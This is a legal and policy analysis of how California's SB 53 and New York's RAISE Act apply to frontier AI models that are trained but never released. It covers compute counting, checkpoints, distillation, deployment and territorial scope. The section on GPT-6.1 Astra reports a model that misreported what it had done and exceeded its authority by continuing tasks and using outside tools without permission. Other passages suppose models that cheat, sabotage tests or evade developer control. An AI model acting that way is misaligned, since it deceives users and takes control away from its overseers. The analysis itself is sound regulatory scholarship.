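# Whether California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover frontier AI models that are never released

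## The two laws and the stages of a model's life before release

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) require companies that train the largest AI models to disclose certain information. Under both laws, the biggest of these companies must publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe, describe each new model when they release it, and report certain serious incidents to a state office. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law requires a company to get approval for a particular model before training or releasing it.

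AI companies also build models that no customer ever uses. Companies use some only internally and abandon others, occasionally because of how the models behaved. Whether the two laws cover such models depends on what triggers each duty, which may be training a model, using it, discovering an incident or releasing it.

### From the first training run to release

Both laws apply to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers make these models in several stages. Engineers call the first stage pretraining. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that contains the final RAISE Act, call it "the original training run". The developer has the model predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data, and keeps adjusting the model's weights to improve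 the predictions. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A run can last months, so the developer saves a copy of the weights at intervals in case machines fail or the run goes wrong. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a complete model that the developer can load, query and train further.

The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as well-answered questions. In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model often writes and runs code or operates other software during this stage, so it can cause damage, or mislead the people training it, well before training ends.

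Evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it behaves. Company staff do most of it, sometimes with outside testers. Internal use is work the model does inside the company, such as writing software or helping with research into the next model. These stages overlap, since engineers may test and use one checkpoint while training continues from another. Release gives outsiders access to the model through a product or a programming interface, or gives them the weights.

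A company can abandon a model at any of these points. It may stop a pretraining run that is going badly. It may find that reinforcement learning has taught a model to cheat on its tasks, and go back to an earlier checkpoint and train it differently. Or it may decide, after evaluation or after weeks of use by its own engineers, that a finished model is too dangerous or too unreliable to sell. The weights stay on the company's machines, where a thief could copy them, until someone deletes them.

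Neither statute has a term for an abandoned model, but both mention the earlier stages. They refer to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the count of computing operations, to "unreleased model weights" in a clause on security, and to the decision to use a model "extensively internally" in a clause on risk reviews.

### How the laws came about

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt at such a law, SB 1047, in September 2024. According to Singer and Phillips-Robins, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025), critics had objected that the bill created new liability for harms caused by AI, required developers to build in a way to shut down their models, and made cloud computing firms verify their customers' identities. Newsom then commissioned a working group of experts. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), set out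 principles under the motto "trust but verify".

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and eleven others, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an approach in which the state lets companies design their own risk management because they hold much of the technical expertise. In return, companies must disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies gain the power to check their claims. Such a law depends heavily on what companies must disclose and when.

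Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, added the working group's recommendations through amendments in July 2025, which he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Later amendments narrowed the bill. One of them, listed in an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), directly affects unreleased models. It replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for models in internal use with a confidential summary to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES). Legislators also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped an earlier version's requirement for outside audits of some systems. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

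New York adopted nearly the same text, but only after rewriting its own law. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, having already agreed with legislators to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her signing memorandum, which complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The agreed rewrite followed on 6 January 2026, and she signed it into law on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. It repealed the 2025 text before that text had applied to anyone and replaced it with one that uses much of California's wording.

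Readers should therefore check the date of any commentary on the RAISE Act. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, for example, describes the December version, which included a test for large developers, based on $100 million of spending on computing, that never took effect.

### Who owes what

The March rewrite replaced the spending test with California's revenue threshold. In both laws, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. A *large* frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are the persons who control the developer, those it controls, and those under the same control. A laboratory with no sales is therefore large if its parent company earns enough, but an independent laboratory with no sales is not, even if it has raised billions from investors,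 because investment is not revenue. Revenue in 2026 determines a company's status for 2027.

| Duty | Who owes it | Trigger and timing | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Applies continuously; review at least once a year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | The public, on the developer's website |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments | Before or at the moment of deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public, on the developer's website |
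| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use; every three months or on another reasonable schedule, which in New York the state office must accept | California: OES. New York: an office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS). Confidential in both |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | California: within 15 days of discovery. New York: within 72 hours of determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred. Both: within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | OES or the DFS office; in the 24-hour case, an appropriate authority such as the police |
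| Ban on materially false or misleading statements | All frontier developers, about catastrophic risk and its management; large ones also about compliance with their frameworks | Making such a statement, unless in good faith and reasonably | No filing; the ban covers statements to any audience |
| Disclosure statement (New York only) | Large frontier developers | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model wholly or partly in New York; renewal every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or the reported facts change | The DFS office, which publishes a list of filers |

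The transparency report is the only duty that depends on deployment, which roughly means making a model available to a third party. The other duties can arise while a model is still inside the company. But the two most relevant to unreleased models, the framework and the internal-use summary, apply only to large developers. So a well-funded independent company that trains a frontier model, keeps it internal and has little revenue would have neither duty, however capable the model.

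The duty to report incidents applies to every frontier developer, not only large ones. Singer and Phillips-Robins describe it as a duty of large developers, but the California and New York laws both impose it on "a frontier developer", without the word "large".

The RAISE Act covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". A released model will usually meet that condition through its users. An unreleased model has no outside users, so it can meet the condition only through the developer's own activity in the state, for instance if engineers in a New York office help to train it or use it in their work. If a company trained a model in Texas and only its staff in San Francisco used it, the RAISE Act would probably not apply to it. SB 53 has no such geographic clause, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely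 with California* concludes that SB 53 may apply outside California.

### What counts as catastrophic risk

The framework, the internal-use summary and parts of the incident report all depend on one term, which the two statutes define in the same words. A catastrophic risk must be both foreseeable and material. It is the risk that what a frontier developer does with a frontier model, by way of "development, storage, use, or deployment", will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property damage or losses of more than $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident a frontier model must be doing at least one of these things:

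- providing expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision in a way that is either a cyberattack or, if a human had done it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft, including theft by false pretense;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Both legislatures excluded some risks from the term. It does not cover information that a model outputs if that information is already public in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Under a separate section of each law, a loss in the value of equity is not damage to property, so a fall in a company's share price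 does not count toward the $1 billion.

The definition lists development, storage, use and deployment, joined by "or", so any one of them is enough. Suppose a company has not released a model that is very good at breaking into computer systems. The risk comes from storage if the company abandons the model but keeps the weights, and it is foreseeable that someone will steal them and that the model will then carry out a billion-dollar attack unsupervised. The risk comes from development if the model could break out of its test environment during reinforcement learning and attack a hospital network. It comes from use if engineers run the model on the company's own systems, where it might escape their control with similar results.

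The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow in other ways. A developer may be alarmed enough to abandon a model that lies to its testers or sabotages the code it was asked to write, but the model poses a catastrophic risk only if harm on the statutory scale is foreseeable and the risk of that harm is material. A thousand thefts of $2 million each would not ordinarily qualify unless they formed a single incident. However, a model can pose a catastrophic risk without having harmed anybody.

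The Wiley alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, adds a condition to the third kind of conduct, evading control, by requiring that the evasion demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The statute uses those words in its definition of a critical safety incident and does not apply that condition here.

### The legal position in December 2026

Only California's law is in force, but New York has begun preparing to enforce its own. The DFS Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust has opened a filing portal and told large frontier developers to register by 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. In its guidance, the office asks for internal-use summaries within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, so the summary for January to March 2027 is due by the end of April. The state's attorney general announced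 an AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

New York's requirements may also expand through regulation, because the DFS office can make rules to implement the Act and can consider additional reporting or publication requirements. SB 53 gives OES no comparable general power. It authorizes OES to make rules only about federal incident-reporting standards that developers may follow instead of California's.

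No enacted amendment to SB 53's definitions or duties was known as of early December. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent AI audits, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes the two bills as additions to California's AI laws and SB 53 as still in force with its original duties.

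The federal government has put considerable pressure on state AI laws but has not yet changed the text of SB 53 or the RAISE Act. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reported in January 2026 that the memorandum creating the task force named interstate commerce and conflict with existing federal regulations among the possible grounds. No court order against either law is known. On 29 November 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* still listed as an open question whether the task force would obtain a ruling before Congress legislated.

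Congress has not done so. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and on 2 December 2026, Keith (2026) still reported no comprehensive federal legislation in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. A new federal law could quickly limit SB 53, which does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

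As introduced in the House in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would stop states from creating "new substantive obligations" for AI developers on incident reporting, outside audits, and openness about risks. On 19 November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, published a summary of a revised version that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. The full revised text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

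## When an unreleased model counts as a frontier model

SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose their duties on frontier developers, and most of those duties concern the developers' frontier models. The laws define both terms by how much computing power the developer used, or planned to use, for training, and neither definition mentions release.

### The model and the company that trains it

SB 53 and the RAISE Act define "frontier model" and "foundation model" in the same words. A frontier model is a foundation model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, or single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A system that only predicts the shapes of proteins would probably not qualify as a foundation model, however much computing its training took. A large language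 model would qualify even when half-trained, because its data and purpose are general from the start.

A frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model, and who "has used, or intends to use," enough computing to reach the threshold. A company therefore becomes a frontier developer on the first day of a large enough run, possibly weeks before it has a frontier model. The company's intention should be easy to establish because engineers choose the size of the model and of its training data in advance. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or a piece of one). Training a model with 500 billion weights on 40 trillion tokens would take about 1.2×10^26 operations, so a company planning this run would know beforehand that it was about to become a frontier developer.

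The words "initiated" and "intends to use" suggest that a company can become a frontier developer before its training run passes 10^26 operations. A company might object that no "frontier model" exists until then, but that reading would leave those words with no effect, and courts normally avoid such readings. SB 53, unlike the RAISE Act, also requires a liberal construction that serves its purposes. The California Legislature assumed that a company can have this status early when it ordered a yearly review of the definitions and asked the reviewers to consider whether a person can tell "before beginning to train" that the law will apply.

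It is less clear whether the unfinished model is itself a frontier model. This matters because a company's framework must apply to its "frontier models", and a reportable incident must involve one. The model definition uses the past tense ("was trained"), which suggests that only operations already performed count. But the developer definition uses "frontier model" for a model whose training has only begun, so the term might include any model being trained toward the threshold. The first reading fits the model definition better, but the second can also be argued, and no court or agency is known to have chosen between them.

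The uncertainty matters most to a company on its first large training run. If it is a large frontier developer, it must publish a framework from the start, even though on the past-tense reading it has no frontier model to apply the framework to. A company that already has a frontier model needs a framework anyway, so the uncertainty affects only whether its new model is covered yet.

Frontier developer status also appears to be permanent. The definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, with no start or end date. A company that trained one in 2024 was a frontier developer when SB 53 took effect, and it remains one even if it deletes the weights.

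### Counting the operations

Both laws count the computing power used in the original training run and in any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

Suppose a company plans a 90-day training run of 3×10^26 operations at a steady pace. The model would pass 10^26 on day 30. If the company stops on day 18, it has used 6×10^25 operations, and the abandoned model is not a frontier model on the past-tense reading. The company was still a frontier developer for those 18 days because it intended to pass 10^26. If it has no other frontier model, that status probably ends when it cancels the run, since it has not used enough computing and no longer intends to. A regulator could reply that the intention at the start is what counts.

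If the company stops on day 45 instead, halfway through the run, it has used 1.5×10^26 operations and has a frontier model. This is true even if the model performs badly and the company abandons it immediately, because the definition doesn't require training to be complete or the model to be useful.

Reinforcement learning can push a model past the threshold of 10^26 operations when pretraining alone did not. A model with 8×10^25 operations of pretraining and 3×10^25 of reinforcement learning has a total of 1.1×10^26, so it is a frontier model. It crossed the threshold two-thirds of the way through reinforcement learning. If it had started to sabotage its tests after only 1×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, its total would have been 9×10^25, and on the past-tense reading it would not yet have been a frontier model.

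That total also depends on what counts as computing "for" reinforcement learning. Suppose half of the 3×10^25 operations generate the model's attempts at its tasks and half adjust its weights. If only the adjustments count, the total is 9.5×10^25, which is below the threshold. Including the attempts seems the better reading, because reinforcement learning cannot happen without them, but neither law addresses the point.

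If a company abandons a model and retrains from an earlier checkpoint, the abandoned model can be a frontier model even though the released one is not. Suppose the 1.1×10^26 model has learned to cheat. The company goes back to the checkpoint from the end of pretraining, applies 1×10^25 operations of different reinforcement learning, and releases the result. The released model's total is 9×10^25, so only the abandoned model is a frontier model. The discarded reinforcement learning probably doesn't count toward the released model's total, because none of its updates are in the released weights and it is hard to see how it helped to train them. The argument for counting it, which would raise the total to 1.2×10^26, is that the developer applied it to the same checkpoint.

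Neither law mentions checkpoints or explains when one model becomes another. Suppose a company trains a model with 3×10^26 operations and keeps a checkpoint from the point where the run had used 7×10^25, which is below the 10^26 threshold. The checkpoint is arguably a frontier model if it is an early state of the finished model, but not if it is a separate model. Treating it as separate fits the definition better, since its weights are the product of only 7×10^25 operations and nothing later in the run changed them. However, if the company fine-tunes the checkpoint with another 5×10^25 operations, the total reaches 1.2×10^26 and the resulting model qualifies.

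This gives a company only limited room to avoid coverage. If a model starts deceiving its developers at 7×10^25 operations and is still deceiving them at 1.1×10^26, the later deception is by a frontier model, whether or not the earlier checkpoint counted as one.

### Building on someone else's model

The counting rule is harder to apply when two companies contribute to one model. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, writes that SB 53 seems to count the original pretraining when a business fine-tunes an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights its maker has published. His example is Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models. If Airbnb fine-tuned a large enough Qwen model for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer. Airbnb might not be able to tell, because Alibaba did not disclose how much computing went into Qwen.

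Curl is probably right about the model but may be wrong about the company. The developer definition depends on how much computing "the person" has used or intends to use. A business that adds 10^23 operations to a model that someone else trained with 1.2×10^26 has not itself used anything close to the threshold. The modified model could be a frontier model even though the business is not a frontier developer. The contrary argument is that the developer definition refers back to the technical specifications for frontier models, which include the rule for adding up computing from different stages. If that rule also applies to the developer, Airbnb would be covered. Which reading is correct determines whether a business that fine-tunes a model and never releases it has any obligations.

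### Distilled models

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", and the student can come close to the teacher's abilities with much less computing. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 2×10^26 operations, decides it is too dangerous to release, and uses its answers to train a student from scratch with 2×10^25. The student is probably not a frontier model. The counting rule includes modifications to an earlier model, but the student has its own weights and is not a modified teacher.

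The result changes if the engineers make the student by cutting parts out of the teacher and retraining what remains. The student is then built from the teacher's weights, so 2.2×10^26 operations seems the right total. Two students with similar abilities could therefore have different legal status because the engineers made them differently.

Curl warns that developers could avoid SB 53 by training a large teacher model and distilling it into a smaller student model below the threshold. The developer could then release the student without the transparency report required for a frontier model. But the teacher would still be a frontier model and its developer a frontier developer, so any duties that apply to unreleased frontier models would still apply to the teacher.

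New York's legislature had dealt with this in its first version of the law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, as well as models distilled from them if the student's own computing cost exceeded $5 million. At a price of $100 million per 10^26 operations, the teacher in the example would have cost $200 million and the student $20 million. The teacher would therefore have qualified, and so would the student if it had "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the teacher's, a condition that could have caused disputes.

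In other ways the 2025 New York text covered less. Developers were to calculate the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, so a fall in prices would have taken models out of the law. At $50 million per 10^26 operations, the model abandoned on day 45 would have cost $75 million and would not have been covered. The text also counted only the cost of "the final training run", a phrase that fits a cancelled run poorly. It applied to a developer that "has trained at least one frontier model" and did not mention developers that had only started training one.

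The March 2026 rewrite of the RAISE Act removed both the cost test and the clause on distilled models. A New York court would have to consider that clause's repeal if asked to count the computing used to train a teacher model toward its student's total.

### Incidents below the threshold

SB 53 encourages but does not require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to California when they involve foundation models that are not frontier models, such as a model abandoned short of 10^26 operations. The company that stopped at 6×10^25 operations could report an incident this way if its other models still made it a frontier developer.

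The provision encouraging reports about smaller models doesn't fit well with the law's definition of a critical safety incident. That definition refers to frontier models throughout, so strictly speaking no such incident can involve a smaller model. Presumably the Legislature meant events that would qualify if the model were large enough. The provision also weakens the argument that small models are covered by implication, because the Legislature considered them and chose only to encourage reports. The California State Assembly committee's bill analysis confirms that amendments had removed foundation models below the computing threshold.

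The RAISE Act has no equivalent provision requesting information about smaller models, though it does not prohibit developers from volunteering it.

### New York's territorial limit

Section 1425 limits the RAISE Act to models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least "in part" in New York. This limit applies to each model separately, so a company that offers a chatbot in New York can also have an abandoned model that the Act doesn't cover. The 2025 text had the same clause.

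If a company trains a model in Texas and abandons it before release, whether the RAISE Act covers the model depends more on what the company's New York staff did with it than on where the company has its headquarters. The location of the headquarters does not settle the question, according to National Law Review.

If an engineer in Manhattan designs the reinforcement learning tasks and starts training jobs on the Texas machines, that engineer is helping to develop the model in New York. The words "in part" set no minimum, so one engineer may be enough. A lawyer or salesperson in the same office who never works on the model would not bring the model under the RAISE Act.

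It is less clear whether testing a model in New York counts. Both laws distinguish "developing" a model from "evaluating" it in their exclusions from deployment, so a New York employee who only evaluates the model may not be developing it. But that employee has to run the model, which may amount to operating it partly in New York even if the machines are in Texas. The same may be true of staff who use it to write software. Since "deployed" already covers models offered to outsiders, the word "operating" adds little unless it includes models that a company runs for itself. It remains unclear whether a model operates where its machines are or where the person using it is.

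Merely storing a model in New York probably does not meet the RAISE Act's territorial condition, because that clause does not include storage, though the definition of catastrophic risk does. If a company trained and used a model only in Texas and later moved the abandoned weights to a server in Buffalo, the Act would probably not apply, even though the weights could be stolen from that server.

If New York engineers build a model and the company then abandons it and keeps the weights in Texas, the RAISE Act's coverage depends on whether "developed" refers to where the model was built or to work still in progress. People say a car is made in Germany long after it has left the factory, and the Act seems to use "developed" in the same way. On that reading, the Act still covers the abandoned model.

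Evidence of an abandoned model's connection to New York is in the company's own records of who worked on it and from where. National Law Review advises companies to prepare a memorandum recording their computing assumptions and New York connections. A company that wrote one for each large training run, including cancelled ones, could later determine whether a model had such a connection.

New York also exempts the Empire AI consortium, as well as accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research. The Act would therefore not cover a university there that trained a very large model for research and never released it. SB 53 has no academic exemption.

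### The disclosure statement

New York can also require a disclosure statement before a company releases anything, because Section 1428 applies to developers that build a frontier model even partly in the state. A company with no products in New York would need a statement if its engineers there were training a model it never meant to sell. The developer must also pay its share of the program's costs.

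The timing is strict for a newcomer. Suppose a retailer with $2 billion in annual revenue begins its first training run of 3×10^26 operations at a data center in Buffalo. It becomes a large frontier developer when training starts, so it should have its statement on file by then. It could argue that it isn't yet developing a frontier model because the model hasn't passed 10^26 operations, but developing a model includes the work done before it is finished, and the argument seems weaker here than elsewhere in the Act.

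The statement would reveal little about an abandoned model, because nothing on the statutory list concerns the models themselves. It must give the developer's names, principal address, New York offices and three levels of contact. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5 percent or more, or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50 percent or more. The DFS office can prescribe the form and require more information, so it could ask developers to identify unreleased models.

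After notice and a hearing, the office may impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file. But a drafting error could complicate enforcement, because that subsection refers to a person who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", and the Act defines only a "large frontier developer". The sensible reading is a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, although a company facing a penalty might argue that the term has no meaning.

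The office's filing portal opened on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The office is not known to have adopted a regulation on what the statement must contain, or on what it means to develop or operate a model "in part" in New York. It has had little time to write one. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that the office's first full-time employee, a deputy director for the RAISE Act, was appointed only in September.

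### California's review of the definitions

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department invited public comments until 1 June 2026. Its web page on the review, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, repeats the existing definitions and proposes no changes. The state's register of official reports, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing as of August, and no recommendations were known in early December.

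On 18 November, the Government Operations Agency, the department's parent agency, released proposals that are separate from the department's review. They include independent testing through all stages of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The proposals do not change the present definitions.

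The Legislature told the department to favor definitions that are simple, that let a company know its status early, and that outsiders can verify. These aims conflict for unreleased models. Adding a teacher model's computing to its student's total would close the gap that Curl describes, but outsiders would then need to know about a teacher that the company may never have mentioned. Even under the current rule, the total is hard to check for a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

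The department can only recommend that the Legislature change the definition, so Curl overstates its power in writing that it "can update this definition". An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators replaced that power with the department's annual report, according to the California State Assembly analysis. Changing the threshold of 10^26 operations, or adding a rule for distilled models, would therefore take a new statute.

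## Deployment, and where transparency reports stop

Only the transparency report depends on deployment, which SB 53 and the final RAISE Act define identically. A developer deploys a frontier model by making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving a third party access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" does not count. Neither law defines "third party".

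### What a transparency report contains

Every transparency report must include seven things:

- the address of its website;
- a way for people to contact it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages the model supports;
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

None of these describes the model's risks. A large frontier developer must also summarize the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to apply the framework to the model. It can leave out less serious faults, such as the model inventing court cases when lawyers ask for precedents.

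Developers can meet the duty with a system card, a longer document that describes a model and the tests its developer ran. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on health advice, hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) and the model's honesty with users. Much of this goes beyond the legal minimum. SB 53 encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices in these reports, while the RAISE Act has no such provision.

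A developer may redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

The report is due "before, or concurrently with, deploying" the model, so a company that never deploys the model cannot break this rule. Finishing training, announcing a launch date, or cancelling the launch does not start a deadline. The required contents fit this reading because they include a release date, which an abandoned model does not have.

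### Testers, customers, partners and staff

Companies often let outsiders try a model before its release, and some of this access counts as deployment. Giving red-teamers access so they can test a model for weaknesses is clearly not deployment, even if there are dozens of them. The GPT-6 Astra card, for example, has sections on outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. If findings like theirs led a company to abandon a model, the company would owe no transparency report.

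However, the exception covers only work on "the frontier model" itself, not use of the model as a tool. If the developer agreed to let a testing firm keep its access and use the model to grade answers from other companies' models, the developer would need a transparency report.

A paid trial is harder to classify. Suppose a company lets six banks try a model for three months at $50,000 each. The small number of customers doesn't help the company, because giving one third party access is enough to count as deployment. The definition doesn't mention payment. The company would have to argue that the trial was mainly an evaluation. That is plausible if the banks run tasks the company chose, report faults, and know that the company will use their reports to decide whether to release the model. It is much less plausible if the banks process real loan applications and the company hopes for feedback.

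The banks are arguably also evaluating the model, in the sense that they are deciding whether to buy it, and the exception does not specify who must do the evaluating. But reading it to include prospective buyers would exempt almost any free trial, and a court would probably hesitate to go that far. If the trial counts as deployment, the report is due by the time the first bank gets access. Abandoning the model afterward would not cancel that duty, so an abandoned model can have a transparency report.

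A restricted release to partners is deployment if the partners use the model for their own work. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra to customers in its Daybreak program ahead of broader availability, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The system card is dated the same day. If OpenAI had cancelled the wider release a week later, it would still have had to publish a transparency report for the Daybreak launch.

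Employees are not third parties when they do their employer's work, so a company with 8,000 staff could use a model for everything it does without having to publish a transparency report. It can also sell software that the model wrote without triggering the requirement, because customers receive the model's output and not the model. But customers are using the model if the company connects it to a customer-service chat window, even if the company never reveals which model is answering them. They probably aren't using it if it only sorts their complaints into folders.

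Neither law settles whether a developer's corporate affiliate counts as a third party. Suppose a laboratory lets its parent company's delivery business plan routes with an unreleased model. The delivery business is a separate legal entity, which suggests that it is a third party. Under both laws, however, affiliates' revenue counts toward whether a developer is large, so a court might treat the group as one company here too. But that rule applies only to revenue, and the legislatures could have excluded affiliates from "third party". The literal reading, under which the laboratory needs a transparency report, therefore seems somewhat stronger.

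### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI had been days or weeks from launching the model and was aiming for October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected to offer the model in ChatGPT and in its coding product, Codex.

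OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users honestly what it had and had not done. It also tended to exceed its authority by continuing a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, and less prone to "laziness", or giving up at obstacles. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within the limits of a task.

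Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on authorization and on how it reported its work to users, according to a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. In another part of the same statement, quoted in Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company too, but "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar".

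News organizations disagreed about whether the decision was final. The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called it a delay, while *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) called it a cancellation. Later events support the second description. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) described the earlier version as scrapped.

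The public therefore learned about GPT-6.1 Astra from journalists and from what Jain told them. SB 53 was in force, but its transparency-report duty did not require OpenAI to disclose any of this. The accounts describe internal tests and mention no customer with access to the model. OpenAI could have cancelled the release without telling anyone and still complied with that duty. The result would be the same under the RAISE Act.

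OpenAI is not known to have published a system card for GPT-6.1 Astra, any scores from the tests it failed, or an account of what happened to its weights. It is also not publicly known whether OpenAI's staff kept using the model. Jain's distinction between development and release allows for continued internal use, because a model can fall short of the standard for customers and still meet the standard for engineers.

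Even if OpenAI had released the model, it might not have had to report both faults. A model's habit of exceeding its authority could easily feature in an assessment of whether it might escape its developer's control, one of the listed routes to catastrophe. Misreporting finished work to a user is harder to connect to harm on the scale the statutes cover. OpenAI might have described it in a system card anyway, as it did with a similar fault in GPT-6.2 Astra. According to that model's card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it and a sister model were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders can read about this fault in a version that OpenAI considered fit for release, but they have no published results from the version that failed, so they cannot tell how much worse it was.

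### System cards for restricted models

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview but restricted access to the model. Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema de IA*, a Brazilian report based partly on Agence France-Presse, says that Anthropic called off the release because the model was good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic then released a derived version in June under tighter restrictions.

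The public therefore had a document about Mythos Preview that it never had about GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic had deployed Mythos Preview, and owed a report, if any outside organizations, however few, could use it to find flaws in their own software. If they could only test the model for Anthropic, the card was voluntary. A card for a restricted model therefore does not necessarily show that companies will disclose more than they must, since the law requires at least part of it whenever a partner can use the model for its own work.

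### When a company releases a later version

A company may build its next model from the weights of one it abandoned. Suppose a company has released version A of a model. It trains version B from A but abandons B because B deceives its testers. It then trains version C from B and releases C. The company must publish a report on C if C is "a new frontier model" or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model".

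Neither law defines "substantially modified", so large developers set their own criteria for when a change is big enough to require a report. Both laws require them to explain those criteria in their frameworks and to comply with the frameworks. A smaller frontier developer doesn't need a framework, so it may not have published any criteria.

If C differs greatly from A but only slightly from the abandoned B, the company might argue that B is the "existing frontier model" and that C needs no report. That would defeat the purpose of the report, because the public has never seen B. A company could even finish a model, wait a month, make a small change and release it with no report. The better reading is that a model is new if no version of it has been deployed, and that otherwise the company should compare it with the last version it deployed.

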